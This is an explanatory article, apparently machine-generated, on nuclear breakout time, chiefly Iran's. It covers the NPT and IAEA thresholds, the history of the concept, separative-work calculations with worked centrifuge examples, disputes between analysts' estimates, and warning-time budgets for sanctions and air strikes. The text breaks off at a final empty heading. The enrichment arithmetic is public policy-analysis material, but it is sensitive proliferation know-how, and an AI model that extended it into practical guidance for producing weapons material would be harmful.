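# Nuclear breakout time and efforts to slow weapons programmes at their source

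## What breakout time is and why governments measure it

Breakout time is the time a state would need to produce enough weapons-grade material for one nuclear bomb, counted from the decision to do so. It does not include the time needed to build the bomb itself. Governments use it to estimate how much warning they would have. If a state is a year away from having enough material, other states have at most a year to notice and stop it. Nearly all the public argument over breakout time has been about Iran, but in principle every country has one, and for a country with no nuclear industry it would be many years.

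### Two routes to bomb material

Natural uranium is a mixture of isotopes, which are varieties of one element with slightly different weights. About 0.7% of it is uranium-235, the kind a bomb needs, and almost all the rest is uranium-238. Enrichment means raising the share of uranium-235. Defense One's *How Quickly Could Iran Get a Nuclear Bomb?* (2020) explains that a plant splits a stream of uranium into two, one richer in uranium-235 and one poorer. Fuel for power stations usually contains 3 to 5% uranium-235. Uranium with less than 20% counts as low-enriched, uranium with 20% or more as highly enriched, and weapons-grade uranium has about 90%. No physical barrier separates these levels, so a state that can make reactor fuel has most of what it needs to enrich uranium further.

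Most modern enrichment plants, including Iran's, use gas centrifuges. Operators turn the uranium into a gas, uranium hexafluoride, and feed it into a cylinder that spins at very high speed. The heavier molecules, which contain uranium-238, drift towards the wall, and operators draw off gas from nearer the middle that is very slightly richer in uranium-235. A single machine achieves little, so plants link hundreds or thousands of centrifuges in arrays called cascades. Engineers rate each machine by its separative work, the standard measure of enrichment effort.

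The other route to a bomb is plutonium, which forms in any uranium-fuelled reactor when uranium-238 absorbs neutrons. The state then has to extract it from the intensely radioactive spent fuel through a chemical process called reprocessing. Iran had an unfinished reactor at Arak that might have produced plutonium, but it had no reprocessing plant, so the debate about Iran has been almost entirely about centrifuges.

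Making the fissile material is usually the slowest part of getting a bomb. Kelsey Davenport and Julia Masterson call it "arguably the most resource-intensive and difficult step" in *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran’s Nuclear Program* (Arms Control Association, 2020). It is also the hardest part to hide, since it takes large plants, thousands of specialised machines and tonnes of mined and processed uranium. Work on the explosive device needs far less space, and Davenport and Masterson note that a state could conceal it more easily.

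That is consistent with reports that Iran was, at times, a week from having enough material, because breakout time measures only the time still needed. Iran had already spent decades building its enrichment industry and stockpiling partly enriched uranium, so little work remained.

### The treaty, the inspectors and one bomb's worth

A state can do most of this legally. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China, all of which had exploded a device before 1967. Every other party promises never to make or acquire nuclear weapons, but keeps its right to peaceful nuclear energy. The treaty sets no limit on enrichment. These states accept safeguards to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) applies the safeguards through accounting,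 cameras, seals and inspections. Iran is a party to the treaty, while India, Israel and Pakistan never joined and North Korea withdrew in 2003. Simon Henderson explained for the Washington Institute in 2021 that "breakout", in its legal sense, means breaking out of the promises made under the treaty.

The IAEA also defines the unit analysts usually use, the significant quantity, which is the approximate amount of material for which the possibility of making one bomb cannot be ruled out. In its *Safeguards Glossary*, the IAEA (2022) puts it at 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 8 kg of plutonium. Secondary accounts sometimes get the plutonium figure wrong; Davenport and Masterson, for example, give 4 kg. The 25 kg refers only to the uranium-235, so at 90% enrichment a significant quantity is nearly 28 kg of uranium.

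These are planning figures that allow for the material a state would lose in processing and machining. The IAEA warns against confusing them with critical masses, the smallest amounts that can sustain a chain reaction. An experienced weapons state can manage with less material, but a beginner might well want more. Davenport and Masterson think it highly improbable that Iran would break out of the treaty for a single untested device. Crisis Group's *Missing the point on Iran’s nuclear breakout time* (2015) points out that a state wanting one bomb to test and one to keep would need twice the material, which doubles the estimated breakout time.

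### Why the headlines contradict each other

Time to a weapon is breakout time plus the time the state needs to build a working device. The state must turn the enriched gas into metal, shape the metal, assemble the rest of the device around it and, for a usable arsenal, fit the device to a missile. Press reports often call this longer period breakout time too, and politicians switch between the two meanings, sometimes within a sentence.

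The time Iran would need to produce enough material for a weapon is easily confused with the time it would need to build one. According to press accounts cited by Davenport and Masterson, a leaked Israeli assessment from June 2020 concluded that Iran could have enough material for a weapon in six months but would need about two years to build a bomb. A headline saying that Iran was "six months from a bomb" would therefore misreport the assessment.

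The same confusion surrounded the American and Israeli strikes on Iran in June 2025. That March, the US director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, had told Congress that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon. On 10 June, General Michael Kurilla of US Central Command said that if Iran chose to sprint, it could produce its first weapons-grade material in roughly a week and "up to ten nuclear weapons in three weeks". His estimate switched from material to weapons. When asked about Gabbard's assessment, President Trump said she was wrong. But an analyst quoted by PolitiFact saw no conflict between being weeks away and not having decided to build. The estimate in weeks described how quickly Iran could act if it made that decision, while Gabbard was describing what it had chosen so far.

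Some of the contradictions come from doubtful assumptions about what Iran still has. In February 2026, eight months after strikes that Trump said had obliterated the programme, his envoy Steve Witkoff said Iran was "probably a week away" from bomb-making material. Sherman (2026) asked specialists about the remark for PolitiFact. Brendan Green, who studies nuclear strategy at the University of Cincinnati, thought a week reasonable if Iran still had both its enriched uranium and enough centrifuges, but did not know whether it had either. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association thought months more likely. On 4 March, with a new war under way, Trump claimed that without the latest strikes Iran "would have had a nuclear weapon" within two weeks. That claim confuses material with a bomb and relies on the same doubtful assumptions as Witkoff's. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Negotiators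 Were Ill-Prepared for Serious Nuclear Talks With Iran* compares it with Gabbard's testimony two weeks later that Iran had made no effort to rebuild its enrichment capability.

Building a weapon takes longer than breakout, but nobody outside Iran can be sure how much longer. Crisis Group estimated in 2015 that it would take a further 6 to 18 months. Emma Sandifer of the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, in FactCheck.org's *Assessing Trump’s Claims on Iran’s Nuclear and Missile Capabilities* (2026), suggested "perhaps months to a year". Henderson found some analysts who said two years and others who assumed that Iran had already done most of the work. The estimates vary so widely because a state can prepare everything except the enriched uranium in advance. For its own planning, the IAEA allows only one to three weeks to turn highly enriched uranium compounds into metal bomb components,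 assuming that the facilities exist, the processes work and the non-nuclear parts are ready. Breakout time is most of the time to a weapon if that assumption holds, but may be a small fraction of it otherwise.

The best argument for ending the breakout measurement when a state has enough material for a bomb is that the material is harder to find after that. Until then, the uranium is in plants that other governments can locate and could bomb. Afterwards, the state could move a few dozen kilograms almost anywhere, and outsiders would have to guess where it was.

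But they can only watch the plants they know about. Sneak-out means producing weapons material at secret sites instead of declared, inspected ones. In *Iran's Nuclear Breakout Time*, a Washington Institute fact sheet from March 2015, Olli Heinonen, the IAEA's former head of safeguards, called it the hardest violation to detect. According to Crisis Group, virtually every country that sought nuclear weapons in the preceding three decades took this route, including North Korea, Iraq, Syria and Libya. Iran built its enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow in secret and declared them only after Western intelligence agencies had exposed them. Published breakout estimates are based on known machines and stocks, so if a country had a secret plant, its real breakout time would be shorter than the estimate.

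### How the term became the yardstick

The idea is nearly as old as the atomic bomb. In March 1946 the US State Department published the *Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, a plan for international control of atomic energy. The report argued that any such system must give danger signals early enough to leave other nations "time adequate" to act. It proposed that an international authority own the dangerous plants, so that a government seizing one would reveal its intentions while others could still respond.

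The following month a group of Manhattan Project scientists, including J. Robert Oppenheimer and Hans Bethe, produced something close to a breakout estimate. They were assessing how much safety the world would gain from "denaturing" nuclear material, which meant mixing in another isotope to make it unsuitable for weapons. A state would need separation plants to undo the mixing. The scientists estimated in the State Department's press release of 9 April 1946 that building such plants and processing enough material for a significant number of bombs would take between one and three years. If the plants were already ready, it would take "some months". They therefore thought it unwise to count on as much as a year's delay without reasonable assurance that no such plants existed. Like a modern estimate, theirs depends mostly on what a state has already built and is only as good as the assurance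 that nothing is hidden.

Breakout time became a common term in Washington during the Iran talks of 2013 to 2015. Iran and six powers (the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany, Russia and China) reached an interim deal in November 2013, then began negotiating a lasting one. In April 2014 Secretary of State John Kerry told a Senate committee that Iran could produce enough material for a bomb in about two months. Asked whether the aim was a year, Kerry would not commit to a figure but said six to twelve months would be "significantly more", according to The Iran Primer's *Kerry: Talks Aim to Extend Breakout Window*. Robert Einhorn, the State Department's special adviser on nonproliferation until 2013, had asked for the same range as a minimum in a Brookings Institution report quoted in Common Dreams' *US Political Breakout Demand Could Derail Iran Nuclear Talks* (2014).

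Slate's *The Trouble With “Breakout Capacity”* (2014) describes negotiators in Vienna discussing how many centrifuges Iran might keep, while members of Congress and others in Washington translated every proposal into months of breakout. Breakout time was not formally under negotiation at that stage. But a deal might trade fewer centrifuges against a larger stockpile, or old centrifuges against better ones, and hardly anyone in Congress could judge such a bargain directly. Breakout time reduced it to a single number of months, which everybody could understand.

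In April 2015 the White House published an official estimate of Iran's breakout time in *Parameters for a Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*, a summary of the framework agreed at Lausanne. The document defined the "breakout timeline" as the time Iran would need to acquire enough material for one weapon. It put the current figure at two to three months and said the deal would extend it to at least a year, for at least ten years. Energy Secretary Ernest Moniz, who had negotiated the technical terms, told reporters at the White House that the limits on centrifuges and research had all served an objective "expressed as this breakout time of a year". Supporters of the final deal, the JCPOA, then cited the twelve months as proof of success, while critics complained that it was too short and would last only a decade.

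Breakout time measures capacity, so neither side could use it to determine whether Iran wanted a bomb. Crisis Group observed in 2015 that Iran's breakout time had been under six months for four years, yet Iran had not rushed to build a weapon. This counts against the common assumption that a state will build a bomb as soon as it can do so quickly, though one country's behaviour over a short period does not prove that short breakout times are harmless.

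### Lengthening the time

To lengthen a state's breakout time, governments have to limit the number and quality of its centrifuges and its stock of partly enriched uranium. They can use export controls to deny it specialised parts and materials. They can persuade it to accept caps, as in the JCPOA, which cut Iran's installed centrifuges by about two-thirds and its stockpile of low-enriched uranium from roughly 10,000 kg to 300 kg. They can also damage what it has by sabotage or bombing. None of these measures removes the engineers' knowledge of how to rebuild, so gains in breakout time tend to be temporary.

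Inspections help other governments discover a violation sooner. They don't slow the centrifuges, so a state under perfect surveillance could have the same breakout time as a state under none. Heinonen treats breakout time as the sum of detection time and action time, so each week spent discovering a violation leaves one week less to respond. Governments would have five and a half months to act if inspectors caught a six-month breakout after two weeks, but only four months if a twelve-month breakout went unnoticed for eight.

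## How breakout time is calculated

To estimate breakout time, analysts work out how much enrichment effort a state would need to turn the uranium it already has into one bomb's worth of weapons-grade uranium, then divide that by the effort its centrifuges can deliver in a year. The formulas are in textbooks, and nobody in the Iran debate disputes them. But estimates for the same programme have ranged from two to eighteen months because analysts disagree about the inputs.

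### Feed, product and tails

Engineers call the uranium that enters an enrichment plant the feed, the richer stream that leaves it the product and the poorer one the tails. Write F, P and T for the masses of feed, product and tails, in kilograms of uranium, and xf, xp and xt for the fraction of each that is uranium-235. No uranium disappears, so F = P + T. No uranium-235 disappears either, so F·xf = P·xp + T·xt. Together these equations give the feed needed for each kilogram of product:

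F/P = (xp − xt)/(xf − xt)

If the feed is natural uranium with 0.711% uranium-235, the product is enriched to 90% and the tails contain 0.3%, then F/P is 0.897/0.00411, or about 218. The plant therefore needs about 218 kg of natural uranium for every kilogram of weapons-grade uranium. A significant quantity at 90% is 27.8 kg of uranium, so making one takes about 6.1 tonnes of natural uranium.

### Separative work

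Mass balance shows how much uranium a state needs but not how long the job takes. For that, analysts use the separative work unit (SWU):

SWU = P·V(xp) + T·V(xt) − F·V(xf), where V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x/(1 − x))

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and V, the value function, gives the value of a kilogram of uranium based on its uranium-235 concentration. V is zero for an even mixture of the two isotopes and rises as the mixture gets purer in either direction. The separative work is the value of what comes out of the plant minus the value of what went in. Since V is a pure number, separative work has units of kilograms, although a SWU does not measure the mass of any material.

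The physicist Jeremy Bernstein (2009), in *SWU for U and Me*, traced the unit to an unpublished paper that Paul Dirac wrote in 1941 and to a 1942 paper by Klaus Fuchs and Rudolf Peierls. Fuchs and Peierls began with the change in entropy when a device makes a small separation. They divided it by x(1 − x), the share of molecule pairs that are unlike, reasoning that effort spent on like pairs achieves nothing. V is the function whose second derivative matches the result. Bernstein was not persuaded by the division, since a centrifuge acts on single molecules, not pairs. He also stressed that the formula gives the minimum work needed to separate isotopes, not the actual work.

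This objection matters less for breakout estimates than it might seem to, because analysts mostly infer a centrifuge's rating from what a plant has produced rather than deriving it from thermodynamics. The rating therefore already reflects friction and other losses. Analysts need V to provide a common unit, in which a given machine does roughly the same amount of work in a year whether its gas is enriched to 1% or 50%. V does this at least approximately; otherwise, they could not simply divide the work by the capacity.

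### A worked example

For the same natural uranium, 90% product and 0.3% tails, V is about 1.76 for the product, 5.77 for the tails and 4.87 for the feed. Each kilogram of product therefore takes 1.76 + (217 × 5.77) − (218 × 4.87) SWU, or about 193 SWU when calculated with unrounded values. A significant quantity, which is 27.8 kg of product, takes roughly 5,400 SWU.

Suppose a state has 9,000 IR-1 centrifuges, Iran's first-generation model, and each delivers 1 SWU a year. The plant's capacity is then 9,000 SWU a year. Dividing the 5,400 SWU required by that capacity gives a breakout time of 0.6 years, or about seven months.

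Heinonen's fact sheet for the Washington Institute gave almost the same answer, six to seven months, in March 2015, when Iran was running about that many IR-1s. He used 5,000 SWU and 27 kg of uranium. A slightly different choice of tails would explain most of the gap. The physicist Richard Garwin built a spreadsheet for these calculations, which Henderson published through the Washington Institute. With 0.4% tails, it gives 170 SWU per kilogram instead of 193, which shortens the worked example to a little over six months. The plant then needs more uranium, 288 kg of feed per kilogram of product or about 8 tonnes for one bomb, because it discards uranium-235 that it could have recovered.

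### Why the stockpile dominates

Most of the work of making weapons-grade uranium comes at the beginning. Of every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, 7 are uranium-235. If we ignore the few of these that would be lost in the tails, the plant has to remove 860 atoms of uranium-238 to reach 5% uranium-235. Going from 5% to 20% means removing another 105, and from 20% to 60% another 23. The last step, from 60% to 90%, removes only 4.

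In 2025, after the June strikes, the website Iran Watch calculated the work needed to make fuel for five weapons from three different starting materials. Five was the number Iran had aimed for in its secret programme before 2004. The last column below divides the work by the capacity of a hypothetical plant with about 14,300 SWU a year.

| Starting material | Feed needed | Work remaining | Share of work already done | Time |
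|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium | 22,425 kg | 19,464 SWU | none | 496 days |
| "Up to" 5% | 2,136 kg | 5,987 SWU | 69% | 153 days |
| "Up to" 60% | 167 kg | 561 SWU | 97% | 15 days |

The same centrifuges need sixteen months to make the same product from natural uranium, but two weeks from uranium enriched to 60%. This difference, a factor of more than thirty, is larger than any plausible disagreement about centrifuge performance could produce.

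For the table, Iran Watch assumed that each finished core would contain 16 kg of highly enriched uranium, and that Iran would have to produce 20 kg to allow for losses. It set the tails at 0.3%. Because the IAEA reports stocks as enriched "up to" a level, Iran Watch also assumed they were less enriched than their labels, counting the 5% stock as 4.5% and the 60% stock as 54%. Using the labelled levels would lower the remaining work from 5,987 to about 5,560 SWU for the 5% stock, and from 561 to about 450 SWU for the 60% stock. Iran Watch's assumption therefore lengthens the estimated breakout time, but not by enough to change the overall conclusion.

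Some evidence supports this caution about labels. In *Iranian Breakout Estimates and Enriched Uranium Stocks* (2020), Albright and Burkhard compared Iran's reported output with the expected capacity of its centrifuges. Enriching all the new uranium labelled "up to 4.5%" to a full 4.5% would have taken about 600 SWU a month, but Iran's two production plants should have managed about 400. One likely explanation was that much of the uranium was below 4.5%.

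Other sources give similar shares. In Garwin's spreadsheet, enriching 19.75% uranium to weapons grade takes 17.7 SWU per kilogram, compared with 170 when starting from natural uranium, so about 90% of the work has already been done by just under 20%. The Arms Control Association gives the same figure. For 60% uranium, *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring Report* (Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso, 2025) gives 99%, while Iran Watch's numbers imply 97%, so very little work remains by either estimate. The exact share depends on how much uranium-235 the plant leaves in the tails of the last step.

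In *Kemp: Setting a Goal for Iran Talks* (2013), the nuclear engineer Scott Kemp described enriched uranium as "stored" separative work. A state can build up this store openly and under inspection, then draw on it later. Negotiators can therefore allow more centrifuges for the same breakout time if the stockpile is smaller, and Kemp published charts of this trade-off for anyone designing a deal.

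The size of a stock matters as well as its enrichment, because a state with plenty of feed can do less enrichment work by leaving more uranium-235 in the tails. Garwin's spreadsheet gives 63 SWU per kilogram of weapons-grade uranium when the feed is at 3.67% and the tails at 0.4%. A 2026 essay, *Coming Up Short*, assumes tails of 1.5% for the same feed and product and gets about 40 SWU. The work falls by more than a third, but the feed needed per kilogram of product rises from about 27 kg to about 40 kg.

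The division also holds only while the feed lasts. In an example for the Washington Institute, Henderson calculates that a plant with a capacity of 6,000 SWU a year, fed with uranium enriched to 19.75%, could make one significant quantity a month. But each would use nearly 130 kg of that uranium, so a state with 200 kg could make only one at that rate and would have to start the next with less enriched uranium.

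### How the other assumptions move the answer

Even the output of the IR-1, a machine inspectors watched for more than a decade, is disputed. The Federation of American Scientists' *Calculating Output of the New Iranian Uranium Enrichment Plant* gave an early estimate of about 0.5 SWU a year. Iran Watch uses 0.8, based on production records from before 2016, and Kemp used 0.9. In the Washington Institute's *How to Make Sure Iran's One-Year Nuclear Breakout Time Does Not Shrink*, Heinonen and Henderson write that American officials assumed 0.9 to 1.0 during the 2015 talks and that Iran claimed 0.66. In the worked example, 9,000 machines take almost nine months at 0.8 SWU, seven months at 1.0 and five and a half at 1.3.

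The figure of 1.3 has a weak basis. In August 2014 Ali Akbar Salehi, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, said that IR-1s yielded "less than 2 SWUs" in practice. Heinonen and Henderson presumed that he was counting kilograms of uranium hexafluoride, about a third of which is fluorine, and converted his number to 1.3 in kilograms of uranium. So the rating depends on a guess about units and treats an upper limit as a measurement. In data from IAEA reports, the machines only occasionally reached 1 SWU or slightly more. The American government may have had a better source than any of these. According to a 2015 New York Times report cited by the Arms Control Association, it tested its assumptions on its own set of IR-1s.

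There is less evidence about how advanced centrifuges perform. A 2013 study that Albright and Burkhard summarise rated the IR-2m, an intermediate model, at 3 to 5 SWU a year. The breakout time for a hypothetical plant of 3,000 machines was 4.5 months at the low rating and 2.2 months at the high one. For the IR-6, Iran Watch assumes 6.6 SWU a year, while Albright and colleagues infer about 5 from production at Fordow. These ratings matter more than the number of machines. Kemp calculated in 2013 that 1,044 IR-2ms, which Iran had installed but never run, had more than half the potential of all 9,396 IR-1s then operating at Natanz.

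Broken centrifuges lengthen breakout time in the same way as a lower rating per machine. If a fifth of the IR-1s in the worked example failed at the start and nobody replaced them, the time would rise from seven months to nearly nine, the same as if every machine delivered 0.8 SWU. Analysts must avoid counting these losses twice, because a rating inferred from a whole plant's output already includes the machines that were broken or running badly.

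Reconfiguration time is the fixed delay needed to switch the plant from its normal product to weapons-grade uranium. The Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group that has published breakout estimates for Iran, usually allows about two weeks. This adds little to a seven-month breakout from natural uranium. But if the same 9,000 machines started with uranium enriched to 60%, enrichment would take only six days, and a two-week delay would more than triple the total.

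A state might also install more machines during the dash. *Coming Up Short* models this month by month to compare a possible new deal with the 2015 one, and its installation rates can be applied to the worked example. Adding two cascades a month, each of about 170 IR-1s, would shorten the seven months to about six and a half. Adding six cascades a month of machines rated at 6 SWU would shorten them to a little over three. *Coming Up Short* takes the faster pace from Iran's record in 2025, but acknowledges that Iran may have been drawing on stored centrifuges that year, in which case it could not keep up that rate for long. Analysts must also judge which stored machines to include. For January 2016, when the deal's limits took effect, Albright and Burkhard calculate a breakout time of 12.4 months if Iran reinstalled only IR-1s, and seven to eight months if it also brought back 1,000 IR-2ms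 from storage.

Breakout time is proportional to the amount of material assumed per bomb, as long as the feed lasts. The Institute assumes 25 kg of weapons-grade uranium instead of 27.8 kg, which shortens the time by a tenth. Iran Watch's figure of 20 kg shortens the worked example from seven months to five. The 90% enrichment target is also a convention. The IAEA's significant quantity covers any highly enriched uranium, so Iran's 60% stock already amounted to more than six significant quantities in February 2025. Albright and colleagues therefore put Iran's "formal" breakout time at zero, reasoning that it could make crude devices directly from the 60% uranium. They then estimated the time to reach 90%, which is what nearly everyone else means by breakout time.

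A dispute during the negotiations shows how far such choices can add up. An apparently quasi-official Iranian website published a study that put Iran's breakout time at 18 months or more. Albright and Stricker, in *Iranian Breakout Study Drastically Overestimates Time to Nuclear Weapon*, took the study's own data and changed its assumptions one at a time:

- The Iranian study raised the work needed from 6,000 to 10,000 SWU to allow for inefficiencies that were already in its centrifuge ratings. Removing the double count turned a range of 12 to 18 months into 6.7 to 10.5.
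- It started from natural uranium, although Iran had ample stocks at 3.5%. Starting from those cut the time to about a third, or 2.2 to 3.5 months.
- It counted only the 9,000 IR-1s that were enriching and left out another 9,000 that Iran had installed but was not running. Including them halved the time again, to between 1.1 and 1.8 months.
- It allowed at least six months for reconfiguration. Albright and Stricker allowed some weeks, which brought their total to two or three months.

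Albright and Stricker are clearly right about the double counting and the stockpile, since a state in a hurry would use its best feed. Their treatment of the idle machines is more questionable because it assumes that 9,000 centrifuges that had never enriched uranium would start promptly and perform as well as the others. But even if none of those machines ever ran, the stockpile alone would bring the estimate for Iran down to a few months, far below 18 months.

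### From division to simulation

Simple division itself makes breakout look too fast. The SWU formula describes an ideal cascade, in which streams of different enrichment never mix. Mixing them undoes separation the machines have already done. Real cascades are less efficient, especially when operators set them up to make reactor fuel and then use them for something else. Enrichment to weapons grade also usually takes several steps, each with its own losses.

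The Institute worked for several years with centrifuge specialists at the University of Virginia to estimate the shortfall. They simulated how Iran's cascades would perform if adapted to make weapons-grade uranium, varying the stockpile, the number of centrifuges running and whether there was a secret plant. In October 2012 the estimate was two to four months, according to The Iran Primer's *Iran's Enrichment Pace*. A year later it was as little as 1.0 to 1.6 months if Iran used all its uranium enriched to nearly 20%, according to IBTimes UK's *Iran can Make Uranium for Nuclear Bomb in Just One Month*.

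Simulations are slow to run and need specialists, so in 2019 the Institute built a simpler calculator. It starts from the ideal formula and applies corrections taken from the simulations and from operating data. Albright and Burkhard say the corrections generally lengthen the estimates significantly. For example, Heinonen's simple division gave four to six weeks for about 18,000 IR-1s fed with 3.5% uranium. For much the same programme, the calculator gives 2.2 months, including two weeks for setting up, so the enrichment takes a little over seven weeks. Different centrifuge ratings may account for part of that gap.

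The calculator also accounts for thresholds. In February 2020 Iran had about 1,100 kg of usable low-enriched uranium. If it was all enriched to 4.5%, Iran had enough for a bomb and could skip the step that starts from natural uranium. If it was enriched to 3.5%, Iran needed 1,250 kg and would have had to make up the difference from natural uranium, which added nearly two weeks. Uncertainty about the enrichment level accounts for most of the Institute's published range of 3.1 to 4.6 months.

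No state has broken out after analysts published a prediction of its breakout time, so nobody has tested these methods against a real breakout. The closest thing to a test came in December 2024, when Iran began enriching 20% uranium to 60% at Fordow. Albright and colleagues found that an ideal calculation closely matched the declared output if each IR-6 delivered 5 SWU a year. This is encouraging for the simple formula, but it isn't independent confirmation because they derived the 5 SWU figure from the same data.

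Albright and Burkhard call their figures a "realistic minimum", not a best guess. They allow for breakages and known inefficiencies, but not for all the delays Iran's programme has suffered. Kemp leaves out breakages and the time needed to adjust the cascades, and argues that this is the right starting point because it gives the most efficient credible case. Calculating a minimum makes sense for governments that want to know how little warning they might get, but the figure is misleading when politicians quote it as a forecast.

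Dividing by total capacity is also unreliable when very little work remains. In early 2025, Iran's operating centrifuges had a combined capacity of about 43,800 SWU a year, and another 15,000 or so was installed but idle. Dividing the work needed to make 25 kg of weapons-grade uranium from 60% enriched uranium by the operating capacity gives about one day. Albright and colleagues instead assumed that Iran would use only the advanced centrifuges at Fordow, and estimated that it would take less than a week. With so little enrichment left, the estimate depends much less on separative work than on how fast operators can move material and switch over the centrifuges.

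### When the inputs are missing

All these methods rely on the IAEA's counts of centrifuges and uranium, and those counts have stopped. Iran ended the monitoring of its centrifuge production in 2021, so even before the strikes analysts knew how many machines it had installed at declared sites but not how many it had made. By June 2026 the IAEA could no longer report the size, location or chemical form of Iran's enriched uranium, or the state of its centrifuges, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring and NPT Safeguards Reports* (2026). In November inspectors were still barred from the bombed plants. They had also never seen an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared in 2025, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

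Analysts can still calculate breakout time, but only for assumed scenarios. Iran Watch found that once a secret plant was ready, Iran might need less than a month to make fuel for five weapons if it could recover most of its uranium and some of its centrifuges. If it could recover little or nothing, the same task could take several years.

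## How much of breakout time is usable warning

Usable warning is the part of breakout time that remains after other governments have noticed the breakout, satisfied themselves that it is real and agreed on what to do. The state keeps enriching during these steps, so a breakout time of one year gives other governments less than a year to respond. A response can stop the breakout only if it takes less time than the usable warning.

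### The warning budget

Written as a sum, the condition for stopping a breakout is:

breakout time > time to detect + time to confirm + time to decide + time to act

In *Iran on the Nuclear Brink* (2022), Eric Brewer of the Nuclear Threat Initiative describes much the same thing as three clocks. They measure how long Iran needs to produce the material for a bomb, how long inspectors or intelligence agencies need to notice, and how long governments need to respond. Production historically took long enough to allow for both detection and response, but Brewer thought that by mid-2022 it no longer did.

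In *Inflection Point*, Kahl defines a state as having a "breakout capability" once it could produce bomb material so quickly or so secretly that others could not detect it and respond in time. By that definition, a state can acquire the capability without adding centrifuges if inspections lapse or its opponents take longer to agree on a response.

Estimates for the later stages differ widely. Derasat's *The Iran Time Bomb* reprints a 2015 Washington Post article in which Michael Hayden, a former CIA director, Olli Heinonen and Ray Takeyh described these stages for a diplomatic response. American agencies might need months to validate a report of cheating. The IAEA would then have to negotiate access with Iran, which could take months more, and the Security Council would need at least a few months to agree on sanctions. The sanctions would then have to hurt Iran enough to change its mind.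 Chin and Lincy (2015), in *What Does a One Year "Breakout" Really Mean*, concluded that a year was too short for that.

The table compares this route with two kinds of air strike, using illustrative numbers. In every case inspectors visit weekly, as they did in 2022, and the state starts its breakout just after a visit. For sanctions, confirmation takes two months in Washington and two at the IAEA, and the Security Council takes three months to decide.

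| | UN sanctions | Air strikes at a normal pace | Emergency air strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | 7 days | 7 days | 7 days |
| Confirm | 120 days | 14 days | 2 days |
| Decide | 90 days | 14 days | 1 day |
| Usable warning in a one-year breakout | 148 days | 330 days | 355 days |
| Usable warning in a two-week breakout | none | none | 4 days |
| Time needed to act | over a year | 21 days | 2 days |

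A one-year breakout leaves time for either kind of strike, with at least ten months to spare. It does not leave enough time for sanctions, because they would come into force with only about five months left. A two-week breakout leaves time only for the emergency strike, with two days to spare.

Even that is optimistic. Brewer put the flight time for B-2 bombers from Missouri at more than 30 hours, and they would need refuelling aircraft at very short notice. Commanders might also want to suppress Iran's air defences first and protect American bases from retaliation. Iran could use up the two spare days by inventing an accident as a reason to turn inspectors away, though a refusal then would itself be a warning.

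Two weeks is a realistic breakout time. In July 2024 Secretary of State Antony Blinken put Iran's at "one or two weeks", according to JINSA's *Blocking the Breakout* (2024). By May 2025 the US Defense Intelligence Agency thought it was "probably less than one week", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026). If inspectors visited weekly, a state could start and finish a breakout that short between two visits.

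### Whether two months would be enough

Chin and Lincy traced the one-year target to a January 2014 interview with Gary Samore, who had recently stepped down as White House coordinator on weapons of mass destruction. Samore said that a year's notice would be more than enough time "to destroy the facility". By October Kerry had adopted the same figure, but he spoke only of an opportunity to respond. Chin and Lincy thought this obscured the target's dependence on force, the only response that could work within a year. They quoted the Princeton physicist Robert Goldston, who called it "illusory" to expect new sanctions to take only a year to reverse a decision to build a bomb.

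If the response is military, though, a year looks longer than necessary. The former French diplomat François Nicoullaud asked in 2014 why the world would need more than a month or two: "If it can’t make it in two months, why would it succeed in six?" Heeley and Gard's *Iran Negotiations Cannot Be Based on “Breakout” Alone* (2014) estimated that the United States could react in weeks if plans were prepared in advance. Crisis Group thought air strikes were possible within days, and saw little practical difference between breakout times of six, 12 and 24 months. On the table's assumptions they are right, but only narrowly, because air strikes at a normal pace take 56 days from the start of the breakout, which leaves less than a week to spare in a two-month breakout.

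The National Interest's *Iran Talks* (2014) replied to Nicoullaud that a government about to start a war would want allies, and that rushing makes a coalition harder to build. Its own example doesn't clearly support this, because the United States spent months seeking support before invading Iraq in 2003 and still ended up with a small and unreliable coalition. Einhorn (2014), in *Preventing a Nuclear-Armed Iran*, made a better case for more time. Governments would probably begin by clarifying ambiguous evidence and pressing Iran in private, then go to the IAEA's board and the Security Council. These steps could take many months, and if governments skipped them, fewer countries would regard a later attack as legitimate.

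Mosaic's *Iran Negotiations Will Fail Even If They Succeed* (2014) quotes Emily Landau, who expected disputes over interpretation and political constraints "at every turn". Hayden, Heinonen and Takeyh said that Iran would cheat in small steps, none of them serious enough to justify a war. They also noted that the United States had never used force over a breach of an arms-control agreement. That precedent is now a weaker guide to what the United States would do, because in June 2025 it bombed Iran's enrichment plants without any breakout under way.

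So the extra ten months mainly allow for mistakes and delay. Crisis Group's argument holds if inspectors find weapons-grade uranium at a declared plant and governments are ready to act, but it is much weaker if the evidence is a disputed sample or a satellite photograph of a tunnel.

In February 2015, the Foreign Policy Research Institute published an analysis questioning whether more time was even desirable. According to the analysis, a government that had begun a sprint for the bomb was unlikely to negotiate halfway through, and it might be less willing to start if it expected immediate bombing instead of a year of diplomacy. Einhorn agreed that the point was to deter Iran, but thought a long breakout time helped, because Iran could never be sure that others would use the whole period for talks. He also thought no particular length was right, and that a shorter time would be enough if inspectors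 were very likely to catch a breakout early and Iran expected severe consequences.

Another weakness of the budget is that it needs a starting point. FPRI described a "creepout", in which Iran would stop shipping out its low-enriched uranium and blame a technical fault. Its stock would grow past the agreed limit before anyone was sure that a breakout had begun. Samore (2022), in *How Close Is Iran to the Bomb*, used almost the same term for what Iran did after 2019, when it expanded enrichment in small steps, openly and under inspection. Breakout time fell from about a year to a few weeks, and no single step led other governments to use force.

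### Why longer efforts are easier to catch

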